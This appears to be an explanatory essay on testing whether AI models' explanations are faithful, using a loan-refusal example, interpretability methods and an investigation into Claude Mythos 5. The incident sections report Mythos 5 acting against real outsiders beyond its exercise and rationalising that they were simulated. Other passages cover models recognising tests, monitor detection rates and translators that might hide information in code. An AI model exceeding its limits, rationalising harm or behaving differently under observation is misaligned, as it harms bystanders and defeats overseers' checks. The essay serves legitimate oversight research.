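Suppose the model's stated reason for refusing the applicant is that her debt was over 30% of her income. She owes 15 and earns 45, so her debt is 33% of her income. Someone who believes this explanation will expect the model to accept her if she owes 12, and to refuse her if she owes 15, whether or not her postcode is flagged. The investigator can write these predictions down, run the model on the altered files and count how many were right. Researchers say an explanation has counterfactual simulatability if it lets a reader predict the model's answers to altered questions.

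Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, turned this into a test for language models:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Other language models write several related questions that the explanation seems to bear on.
3. A person reads the explanation and predicts the model's answer to each of them. If the explanation implies nothing about a question, it doesn't count.
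4. The model answers the questions. The share of correct predictions is the explanation's precision.

In one case, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca, because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't often eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite.

On yes-or-no general-knowledge questions, readers predicted correctly about 77% of the time from GPT-3.5's explanations and 81% to 84% of the time from GPT-4's, compared with 50% for guessing. Chen and colleagues had expected reasoning written before the answer to be more precise than explanations written afterwards, but found no clear difference. People's ratings of how plausible the explanations were had almost no correlation with precision (0.01), although the raters agreed with one another reasonably well.

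When the models had to explain the answer they had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%. So a model will explain a decision it never made, and comparing the explanation with the model's behaviour can reveal this.

An explanation can be accurate even when a reader's prediction from it is wrong. If a model's explanation is that all omnivores can use chopsticks, a reader will expect it to answer that pigs can. But if the model wrongly classifies pigs as non-omnivores, it will answer that they can't. This is less of a problem with a loan file, as long as the investigator's altered questions change only figures that the explanation mentions.

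High precision can also be misleading. If the bank's model refuses 80% of applicants, someone who always predicts a refusal will be right 80% of the time without reading anything. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore had other language models make each prediction twice, first without the explanation and then with it. Their measure is

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

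If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it adds 6 of the 20 points available, for a score of 30%. A score of zero means the explanation didn't help, and a negative score means it made the predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from existing datasets, such as medical records and 1994 US census data. The two cases in a pair generally differed in at most two facts. Every model's explanations improved predictions on average, by between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) made a similar before-and-after comparison in which people as well as models made the predictions. Mayne and colleagues describe Hong and Roth's results as positive.

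Some of the remaining errors were due to chance, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Always predicting Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have scored 78%. Its explanations scored 36%, so chance accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

Some explanations were misleading, which the average doesn't show. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predicting models got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. GPT-5.2 gave one such explanation in a dilemma about a self-driving car that could continue into four men or swerve into four women. The model chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

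Nobody reading this respectable-sounding principle would suspect that the victims' sex mattered, but one altered case showed that it did. This pattern did not hold when the models predicted people's incomes. In that task, changes in race, sex or age did not make misleading explanations more likely, while changes in education or occupation did. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly struggled to describe how they used the relevant facts and weren't covering up a bias.

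They also asked whether a model knows anything about its own decisions that an outsider doesn't. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The predictions got slightly worse for all five families of models they compared:

| Model family | Own explanation | Explanation from another family |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
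| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. This is probably right, although in some runs the model wrote its explanation before its answer, so the explanation could have shaped the answer. But the outsiders' explanations gave around nine-tenths of the benefit. A well-informed stranger would have guessed most of what a reader learns from a model's explanation. Nisbett and Wilson similarly thought that people explain their own choices from general theories.

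The applicant's investigator can therefore draw useful predictions from the explanation, but she still has to test them, because she cannot tell from the text whether the explanation belongs to the helpful majority or the misleading 5% to 15%. Even accurate predictions don't establish the cause. If people in flagged postcodes mostly have high debts, "her debts were too high" will predict most refusals even for a model that uses only the postcode. So she has to include files that have either high debts or a flagged postcode but not both.

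### Training explanations to match behaviour

If an explanation's predictions are easy to score, developers can also train a model to do better on them. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this with the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Nobody has shown that the results carry over to explanations a model gives afterwards, but the method could apply to both. Their main version uses the cues from hint tests:

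1. The model answers a question with a cue and then without it.
2. A second model reads the reasoning from the first run and predicts the answer without the cue.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the original model rewrites its reasoning to state what the cue did, with up to ten attempts, until the second model predicts correctly.
4. Training makes reasoning that led to correct predictions more likely and the rejected reasoning less likely. The cycle then repeats.

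In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat a donut her husband was saving, and the prompt includes the user's opinion that it wasn't. Before training, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B wrote that eating the donut was a minor matter and answered no. After training, it wrote that the answer would normally be yes but that it would adjust its response to match the user's view, and again answered no. The user's opinion influenced both answers, but only the explanation written after training mentioned this.

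On one set of logic problems, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught 12% of the cases in which a cue changed the answer before the model was trained, and 87% afterwards, with false alarms in under 3% of the other cases. After the training, an investigator would learn much more from a cue's absence from the reasoning. If she thought there was a 30% chance that the postcode decided the case, reasoning that didn't mention it would lower her estimate to about 27% at the 12% detection rate and 5% at the 87% rate, using the formula for silent reasoning and ignoring false alarms.

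She couldn't assume that those rates apply to a postcode flag. Training carried over to new cues of the same general kind, but had little effect with cues against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. Hase and Potts scored the monitor on how well it identified both influenced and uninfluenced cases. For another model, Qwen3-235B, that score rose from 34% to 72% with cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% with cues against one. A flag that marks an applicant as risky is a reason against lending, so it may be closer to the second kind.

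The training helped much less on ordinary altered questions, where nobody plants a cue, improving predictions by about 2 percentage points. On two of the four sets of questions, one of them about law, the improvement came from the model's answers and not its reasoning. Hase and Potts could tell because a predictor that saw only the answers improved as well. The model had become more consistent, so its answers were easier to predict even without seeing its reasoning.

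In *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways to train a model so that its descriptions of its behaviour match what it does. Training can correct the descriptions or change the behaviour to fit them. If the bank's model uses postcodes but denies it, the first kind of training teaches it to admit this, and the second teaches it to stop using them. Pres and colleagues favour both and expect each to help the other, since a better-behaved model is easier to explain and a model that can identify its own faults is easier to correct.

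The second kind of training may well be better for people who apply after it, because the model's statement is true of their cases and the model no longer marks anyone down for their address. But it can mislead an investigator looking into an earlier refusal. If the model refused the applicant in March and the bank retrained it in April, the April version will truthfully deny using postcodes, and every test the investigator runs on it will support the denial. The version that refused the applicant may still have used them. After the first kind of training, the April version's admission could correctly describe the March decision, provided the model's decisions hadn't changed.

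She can find out which kind of change took place by running the same files through both versions. If the decisions are the same and the explanations differ, the training changed the reports. If the decisions differ, it changed the behaviour, and she can learn about the refusal only from the March version. She can't make this comparison if the bank kept only its current model, even if it retrained the model with good intentions.

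Agreement may also hold only in the cases that someone checks. Pres and colleagues concede that consistency "does not, by itself, guarantee transparency or honesty". Training of this kind might encourage a model to form a general picture of itself and its situation, which could help it recognise when someone is testing it and behave accordingly. They reply that more varied checks make such deception harder to keep up. This is a reason for an investigator to write her own cases, since a provider can train a model to pass any published set.

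### Comparing the explanation with the model's internals

Some false explanations predict a model's behaviour perfectly. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 was that it added the digits and carried the one. That method gets every sum right, and the method the model actually used also gets easy sums right, so anyone who believed the explanation would correctly predict the model's answers to other easy sums. Researchers had to examine the model's internal computation to show that the explanation was wrong.

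Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did so by a method that they also demonstrate on a simpler question, the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answers "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. They proceeded like this:

1. The network's individual units are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The researchers trained a stand-in for part of the network, with 30 million units called features, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as Texas. They labelled a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.
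2. They gave the model the question and traced back from "Austin" to see which features had promoted which others. One path led from "Dallas" to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together promoted "Austin". A direct shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" also contributed.
3. This diagram describes the stand-in, so they treated it as a hypothesis about the real model. They then suppressed groups of features in the real model. Without the "Dallas" features, it named other state capitals. Without the features that prompt it to name a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals.
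4. Finally, they replaced the activity for Texas with the activity for California, which they had recorded from a question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento".

The last two steps matter most because a trace, like a written explanation, can look convincing and still be wrong. The researchers used this trace to correctly predict what would happen when they altered the model. They also settled the labels before seeing the results, so they couldn't adjust their explanation to fit.

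For 36 + 59, the trace showed the lookup table working alongside other features that do the calculation. Barez and colleagues say shortcuts like this make an explanation incomplete but not false. That seems generous here, because the model described a different procedure when asked how it got the answer.

In the trigonometry problem with the suggested answer of 4, the trace showed the model using the 4 to get the intermediate value, 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. In an honest derivation, the model would calculate the intermediate value first and use it to get the answer. An investigator could also test this without the trace, by changing the suggested answer to 3. If the model works backwards, it should then write 0.6.

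The same research found this kind of planning in poetry. Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before Claude wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it". Suppressing them there and activating features for "green" changed the last word of the line, but doing the same at other points had no effect. So the model chose the ending first and then wrote towards it, like the loan officer who makes a decision and then drafts a memo.

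Lindsey and colleagues stress that these findings are existence proofs. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Even in those cases, it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The stand-in reproduces the network imperfectly and leaves out the components that determine which earlier words the model uses. Because of how the researchers ran the suppression tests, some of the results inside the network were bound to match the diagram, so they put most weight on changes in the model's final output.

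This method is useful mainly when the model infers something that isn't written in the file. To find out whether a written flag mattered, an investigator can usually just remove it. But suppose the file has no postcode, and the model seems to infer from the applicant's bank branch that she lives in a poor area. If a trace turns up features for poor neighbourhoods, the investigator can suppress them and rerun the case. If refusals then fell from 40 in 50 runs to 12, that would be good evidence that the inference contributed to the decision, provided that suppressing an equally active group of unrelated features left the number near 40. The second test is needed because any large disturbance might change a model's answers.

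### Translating activity into text

By late 2026, Anthropic's researchers had moved away from trying to explain models completely. In December, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team was concentrating on work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring and investigations of misbehaviour. This was partly because models had become better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

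Lindsey wrote that this made it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Activations are long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader, so Anthropic's researchers have also built a tool that translates them into text.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the model under study. One copy writes a description of a list of activations, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals. The idea is that the description has to contain the information in the activations, or the second copy couldn't recover them.

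Anthropic used this tool while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers confirmed these findings by other methods. The tool can also reveal what a model has inferred about a user, such as gender or occupation, which an investigator of a discrimination complaint would want to know.

But nothing in the training explicitly rewards a description for being faithful, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. The two copies could develop a private code in which "the applicant is cautious" meant that she lives in a flagged postcode. The second copy would then rebuild the numbers perfectly, but a human reader would be misled. In practice the descriptions grew more informative as training went on, so this isn't the usual result. Still, the descriptions come from a language model, which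 can write a plausible sentence about almost anything, so an investigator who accepts one without checking it is relying on another model's account instead of the model's own.

Suppose the bank produces a translation of the activity just before the refusal, which reads "high debt, likely to miss payments", and says that this proves the postcode played no part. The investigator could check the translator in four ways:

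1. Try it on cases where she knows the answer. She prepares 60 files with a postcode flag and 60 without, and has the tool translate the activity for each. If it never mentions a risky area for the flagged files, its silence about the applicant means nothing. If it mentions one for many of the unflagged files, it is making things up.
2. Give it the wrong activity. If she feeds it activations from a different applicant's file, or scrambled ones, the description should change. A translator that still writes about high debts is producing what people usually say about refused loans.
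3. Alter the activity that the text describes. She deletes "high debt" from the description, has the second copy turn the shortened text back into activations, and inserts those into the model in place of the originals. Because rebuilding is imperfect, she compares the result with activations rebuilt from the full description. If the model refuses just as often in both cases, she has no evidence that the debt in the description contributed to the refusal.
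4. Use a second method that works differently, and write down beforehand what each result would mean.

The first two checks show whether the text reports what is in the activations, but only the third provides evidence about why the model refused the applicant. A network can represent the fact that someone lives in a risky area without using it, just as its written reasoning can mention a postcode that made no difference. The bank's translation could also miss an effect the postcode had elsewhere in the network, because it covers only one set of activations at one moment. Removing the flag from the file tests for an effect anywhere in the network, so the investigator should do that before accepting any claim that the postcode played no part.

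For the fourth check, Anthropic's team has another tool, the Jacobian lens, which reads concepts from the middle layers of a network using a fixed calculation instead of a language model's description. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reported in October that an improved version was better at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. They asked readers to treat the result like a colleague's preliminary experiments at a lab meeting. If the lens and the translator both pointed to the applicant's neighbourhood, the investigator would have a strong reason to test it. If they disagreed, she could not trust the translator over the lens just because it writes in full sentences.

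## How one investigation tested a model's stated reason

Most experiments on models' explanations use exam questions. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, published a test of the reason a model had given for a real action. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a July incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people who had nothing to do with its task. The model wrote at the time that these people were simulated, meaning that the designers of the exercise had invented them and placed them there for it to find.

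If the model's stated reason was the real one, the model was mistaken about the facts, and clearer facts should prevent a repeat. They won't help much if the stated reason was a rationalization.

### The incident

AISI set several models a security exercise in which an agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions outside the exercise, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected.

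AISI's investigation found no harm from the behaviour. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous activity, and it accepted that these choices partly enabled the behaviour. In some runs, faulty instructions also made it seem that there was no permitted way to reach the data. But the model sometimes left the exercise even when its instructions were correct.

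In August, AISI couldn't say to what extent the model had believed its surroundings were fictional. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore examined how consistently the model claimed that the people were simulated, how this claim related to its decision to act against them, and whether the claim was a reasonable inference from what the model had seen.

The second and third questions are easy to confuse. An actor who shoots a colleague and says he thought the gun held blanks can be wrong about the gun and still be giving his real reason. Showing that the people were real therefore didn't settle whether the model had given its real reason. The investigators also had to find out whether it would have stopped if it had been given good evidence that they were real.

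### Editing the summary and resuming the task

A long run produces more text than a model can process at once, so the software around it periodically has the model summarise its work so far and carry on from the summary. The investigators used these summaries as a place to change the facts:

1. They had the model's work summarised at a point where it had already approached one of the people, a software developer, and was about to take a more serious step.
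2. They made the wording neutral. The original summary called real people "personas", which would have passed the model's earlier conclusion on to it as an established fact. The investigators wrote "people" instead.
3. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the developer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. One edit described the developer's account as older than the exercise. Others put the apparent link down to a coincidence of names, or warned that real people would suffer the consequences.
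4. They let the model resume its task for up to 50 turns. Another program made up a realistic reply to each of its commands, drawing on the original record, so nothing reached the real internet.
5. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it directly whether continuing would harm a real person and whether the developer was within the scope of the exercise.

The investigators ran the fourth step 25 times with no added information and 25 times with each even number of edits from two to 16, for a total of 225 runs for each of ten models. They counted a run as continuing if the model completed, attempted or prepared for a harmful action against the developer.

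This test adds a direct question to the paired test from the loan case, so the investigators can compare the model's behavior with its answer about the same facts.

### What the model did and what it said

After an average of about four edits had added to the evidence, Mythos 5 said more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Yet it continued in all 25 runs with all 16 edits in place. That result is compatible with a true stopping rate of up to 11%, but if the stated reason were correct, the model would nearly always stop.

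The investigators then added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack these people and to undo what it had already done to them. It still continued in 3 of 25 runs, which Järviniemi and colleagues rightly find concerning. The other 22 runs are more useful for judging the test because they show that the model read the edited summary and could act on it. Text in the summary could therefore stop the model, but the facts in the 16 edits, which should have led it to the same decision, made no measurable difference.

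"They are simulated" explains what the model did only if it would have behaved differently towards people it had good grounds to think were real. From this point in the run it didn't behave differently, so the stated reason failed the test.

This doesn't show that the model knew the truth and lied about it. It might have accepted that the developer was real and carried on anyway. Or it might have accepted this at first, then concluded again that the developer was simulated once it resumed the task, and acted on that conclusion. In some of the edited runs, it did write again that the developer was simulated. In those runs, the claim may have helped cause the action, even though it was no longer based on the evidence. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) reports AISI's caution that the model's reasoning may have caused its behaviour or merely justified a strategy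 it was already following.

The article also notes that the questions about harm and the continuations were separate tests, so the model was not admitting the harm and then carrying on within each run. This matters because asking about harm prompts the model to address it, while a model working on a task may never raise the subject. Depending on the model, explicit thought about harm appeared in only 11% to 57% of the runs that continued. In those runs, the model often also stated that the target or the surroundings were simulated. In one run, Mythos 5 noted that a real user was active in a discussion but wrote that the situation was "presumably staged".

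The model may instead have been following its own to-do list. The edited summary still listed further steps against the developer, although the edits added notes that these steps wouldn't lead to the data. A model that treats such a list as an instruction would continue regardless of what it had concluded about the developer. Its stated reason would still be false, but it would involve less self-deception than the investigators suspect.

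Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including Mythos 5, often continued in circumstances where, when asked, they said that continuing would harm a real person. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depends on the question, however. When the investigators asked only whether the developer was real, they found a clear mismatch only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

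### Fifteen bad arguments

To judge whether the claim was a reasonable inference, the investigators asked models whether the developer was real and collected 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid. These are some of them, with how often each appeared in the answers:

| Argument that the developer was simulated | Frequency | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The project contains a settings file for an AI coding assistant | 90% | Many human programmers use one |
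| The developer's profile or project invites contributions | 49% | Real developers often do this |
| The exercise must have a reliable solution | 34% | This assumes that the developer is part of the solution |
| The project matches the theme of the exercise | 21% | The model found it by searching for that theme |
| The date is in 2026 | 12% | It was 2026 |
| Independent sources agree with one another | 1% | Agreement is evidence against a simulation |

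Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than any other model tested, including less capable Anthropic models, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. Every invalid argument on the list supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated, which let the model carry on. The investigators take this as evidence of "motivated reasoning", in which a conclusion depends partly on what it would permit and not just on the evidence for it. They think the most likely motive, if "motive" is the right word, was completing the assigned task.

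The one-sidedness of the mistakes is weaker evidence than it looks. The developer was a real person, so a model arguing for that conclusion had good evidence available and little need for bad arguments. Most mistakes would therefore likely be in arguments that the developer was not real.

A smaller experiment is more persuasive. The investigators took the 25 runs in which Mythos 5 had all 16 edits and asked it about the developer after every turn. As it got further with its actions, it more often said that the developer was simulated and that acting against the developer would help with the task, and its answers contained more invalid arguments. But it hadn't learned anything that would justify the change. Claude Opus 5 judged the evidence in the replies to the model's commands. It found evidence against a link between the developer and the exercise in 18 runs, evidence for a link in one,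 and no evidence either way in six.

When a reason is stated more firmly as an action proceeds, even though the evidence has not changed or points against it, the reason looks as if it was chosen to justify the action. The justices in the census case drew a similar inference from the order of events.

Another weakness is that Opus 5, which did this judging and classified all the other results in the investigation, was one of the models that produced invalid arguments about the developer. The investigators gave it only the commands and replies so that Mythos 5's reasoning couldn't persuade it. That was sensible, but people would still need to check a sample of its verdicts by hand.

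### A hundred other scenarios

One incident could be a fluke, so the investigators also built 100 simulated security exercises, each with a clearly specified target, and ran eight models through them. Each exercise began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. The investigators recorded how far each model progressed through five stages, from looking into an outsider to attempting a seriously harmful act against one.

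| Model | Runs | Reached the last stage | Wrote that its tool results were fabricated | Main reason it wrote for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | 89% | Harm or scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | 24% | Harm or scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Under 10% | Harm or scope |
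| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Under 10% | Harm or scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Under 10% | Harm or scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |

The rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model hit the length limit in 153 of its 200 runs.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both score zero, but the last column suggests that they held back for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that going further would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that it wouldn't work, so it might go further in an easier case. These are also stated reasons, taken from the models' own reasoning text, and the investigators did not test them as they had tested the claim about the simulated developer. They could have removed the practical obstacles to see whether GPT-5.5 then went further.

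### Replays that were themselves simulations

The most serious objection to this test is that the developer really was simulated in the replays, with a program inventing everything the model saw. If Mythos 5 noticed this, its stated reason was true of the replay, whatever the edited summary said, and carrying on would have harmed nobody. The finding that evidence made no difference would then have arisen because the simulation was unconvincing.

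The investigators left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident because its outputs so often described its situation as a possible simulation that they could not draw confident conclusions from its behavior. In 89% of runs across the 100 scenarios, it generated text stating that its tool results were fabricated.

Only 9% of the replays of the incident contained reasoning by Mythos 5 about whether its tool results were simulated. A suspicion that rare can't explain why the model continued in all 25 runs with the full set of edits. Hint tests show that models often leave an influence out of their reasoning, so the suspicion may have been more common than 9%. But for the stated reason to be true, the model must have suspected a simulation in nearly every run, usually without writing it down, even though when given the same summary it usually answered that a real person would come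 to harm. Those answers would then be the false statements. An investigator would still have found that the model's words and conduct disagreed, but would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which one to distrust.

The model's answers cannot settle the matter either, because they vary with the circumstances in which it is questioned. In its September study of a separate incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic found the model more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. Mythos 5 also stopped in that study when the evidence became unambiguous, so the insensitivity that AISI found may depend on the situation or on how the investigators present the facts.

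At least the original conduct doesn't depend on the replays, because it took place on the real internet. Only the explanation of it does.

A model that thinks nothing in a replay is real may do things it would otherwise avoid, and the replay will then exaggerate the danger. The replay will hide the danger if the model behaves better than usual, as it may when it suspects that researchers are testing whether it respects limits. Mythos 5 mentioned this second possibility in 2% of its runs in the 100 scenarios, but when asked afterwards, it correctly identified the purpose in 45% of its answers. The later Anthropic models mentioned it much more often during their runs.

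Järviniemi and colleagues concede most of this in the limitations section of the AISI report. They add that all the evidence comes from security exercises, and that their analysis relies heavily on models' reasoning and answers, which come from the systems under investigation and which nobody knows how to verify. They still say they couldn't have understood the incident without the reasoning text. This is consistent with their caution because the text, as in Anthropic's September study, supplied a claim to test with replays. The diagnosis of motivated reasoning is more open to doubt because it depends on reading the arguments and counting the bad ones.

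### Anthropic's analysis of the same transcripts

Anthropic published its own analysis on the same day. The two organisations had shared findings while they worked, so the second analysis isn't a fully independent check, but the methods differed. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) gives the main results from Anthropic's replays:

| Where the replay began | What Anthropic changed | Result |
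|---|---|---|
| Before the model turned on outsiders | Nothing | It went ahead in 83% of replays |
| Before the model turned on outsiders | Its earlier reasoning now noted possible harm to real people | It went ahead in 13% |
| Middle or late in the episode | Nothing | It stopped in 2% |
| Middle or late in the episode | The transcript now showed that the developers were real | It stopped in 5% |

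The last two rows are consistent with AISI's result. Once the model had begun, evidence that it was dealing with real people hardly affected it. Anthropic suggests that a kind of "momentum" kept it going.

The first two rows show that, early on, a note about harm in the model's own reasoning cut the rate by 70 percentage points. The model's written reasoning could therefore strongly affect its decision as it was being made, and an investigator shouldn't conclude from AISI's replays that this reasoning never affected its actions. Those replays started after the model had already approached the developer, so they tested why it continued rather than why it began.

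Anthropic's early edit changed the model's reasoning, while AISI's changed the facts in the summary, so the edits differed in type as well as timing. Nobody can tell from these figures alone which difference mattered. Adding facts at the early point while leaving the reasoning alone would help to separate the two. The early result shows that a thought about harm would probably have prevented the original decision, but not that the claim about simulation caused it. The model may have started simply because it never had that thought about harm.

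Both analyses found that Mythos 5 behaved worst among the models they compared and that newer Claude models did much better. In Anthropic's replays, newer models, including Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, began acting against outsiders 0% to 13% of the time. Anthropic suggests that better training may be part of the reason for the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved cautiously because they recognised a test.

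Anthropic has some evidence for its view. In September it reported that adding more training exercises aimed at good conduct reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of the training. But AISI's objection applies to any such test that a model might recognise, and models are recognising tests more often. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) compares the share of Anthropic's audit transcripts in which internal readings linked an awareness of being tested to a choice the model made. The share was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema criticises Anthropic for saying little or nothing about which way the awareness pushed those choices, or how far.

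To settle the disagreement, someone with access to the model's internals could suppress the activity associated with being tested and run the same scenarios again. If Opus 5.5 still held back, the improvement would look genuine. If it began to behave like Mythos 5, the good results would mostly be an effect of being tested. For now, AISI has the stronger position because it claims only that the cause is unknown. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in the improvement being genuine, although it listed several limits of its own analysis, including that it had tested other models on a record that Mythos 5 had produced. A model may be more likely to abandon another model's plan than its own.

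### The access behind the result

AISI could run this test because it had conducted the original exercise and held its records. It also had access to the model with the filters off, as they had been in July, to the process that had produced the original summaries, and to the full reasoning text. Under terms agreed with Anthropic, a few researchers at each organisation could read unredacted transcripts, and a larger group could read redacted ones.

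Access to the full reasoning mattered because summaries alone could have misled the investigators. When they ran replays with only summaries of the reasoning, between 15% and 45% of the transcripts, depending on the model, contained text refusing to continue. A similar refusal appeared in the original record. The investigators think that a separate model, used to summarise the reasoning, wrote these refusals itself. An investigator who had only the summaries might have reported that Mythos 5 had misgivings and overrode them, when the refusal probably came from the summarising model.

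AISI suspects that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. It had no detailed information about how Anthropic had trained the model, so it can't test this, and its evidence for a cause is indirect. Anthropic can examine the training. In its September study of the separate incident, it looked for the source of the biased reasoning but found no single root cause. It found instances of it during training, but they didn't become more frequent as training went on, which counts somewhat against AISI's hypothesis.

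AISI also had a stake in the explanation. It had designed the exercise, made the configuration errors and left the internet connection open, so an explanation that focused on the model's faults suited it better than one that focused on AISI's. It has published both kinds of explanation, and it is giving METR the transcripts and relevant access for an independent review.

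## Whether people can use an explanation to catch errors

AISI's researchers had the full records and could run hundreds of replays to test one model's stated reason. Most people who review AI decisions have only a few minutes and the explanation on the screen. A reviewer at the bank, for example, might have to approve or overturn a recommendation to refuse an applicant, based on a paragraph of reasons. If she approves every recommendation that comes with a sensible paragraph, her review won't protect applicants from the AI's errors.

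In most experiments, explanations have not reduced overreliance, which is researchers' term for accepting an AI system's answer even though it is wrong. Explanations were supposed to help, on the theory that a bad explanation would reveal a bad answer.

### When checking is cheaper than starting again

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves people's decisions only if it lets them verify the answer with less work than solving the problem themselves. Suppose an AI system answers that a maze has a way out. With only that answer, a person has to trust the system or solve the maze. If the system also draws the route, the person can verify the answer by checking that the line reaches the exit without crossing a wall.

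Suppose a system diagnoses pneumonia and cites a fever, a cough and a shadow on the X-ray as its reasons. A doctor can confirm all three in a minute, but other illnesses cause the same signs. To check the diagnosis, she still has to weigh the alternatives, as she would have without the system.

A list of reasons can sometimes expose an error, as when a system diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. But Fok and Weld think this is rare, because systems often make mistakes for reasons that look plausible. A system can also reach the right answer for a bad reason, so a doctor who spots a bad reason still has to make the diagnosis herself.

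Even the maze route can prove only that the maze has a way out. If the route crosses a wall, there may still be another that works. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, Fok and Weld expect that a route to one of them would help very little, because people would need to see the best route to each.

Fok and Weld reviewed 29 earlier experiments for cases where people working with an AI system outperformed both people alone and the system alone. This happened in all five experiments whose explanations let people verify the answer. It also happened in three of the other 24, but in those three, people did just as well with only the answer and a confidence score. One of the experiments where it didn't happen was a lending task whose explanations gave a score for each factor. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations counted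 as verifiable.

### Making the check harder or easier

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested a similar idea by varying how hard the AI's answer was to check. In five experiments, 731 participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. An AI system suggested an exit and was generally right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the route, either as a line on the maze or as written directions such as "left, up, right". When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

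The table shows how much each change reduced overreliance. The estimates come from a statistical model and aren't percentages. If the range includes zero, the experiment found no clear effect.

| Comparison | Estimated reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn route instead of none, small maze (10 × 10) | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Drawn route instead of none, medium maze (25 × 25) | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
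| Drawn route instead of none, large maze (50 × 50) | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Drawn route instead of written directions, large maze | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Bonus of 50 cents per correct maze instead of 1 cent | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

Drawing the route on the maze clearly helped people catch errors only when the maze was hard to solve without it. People given the same route as written directions accepted wrong exits about as often as people given no explanation. Money also affected how often people accepted wrong exits, so overreliance is at least partly a choice about whether checking is worth the effort.

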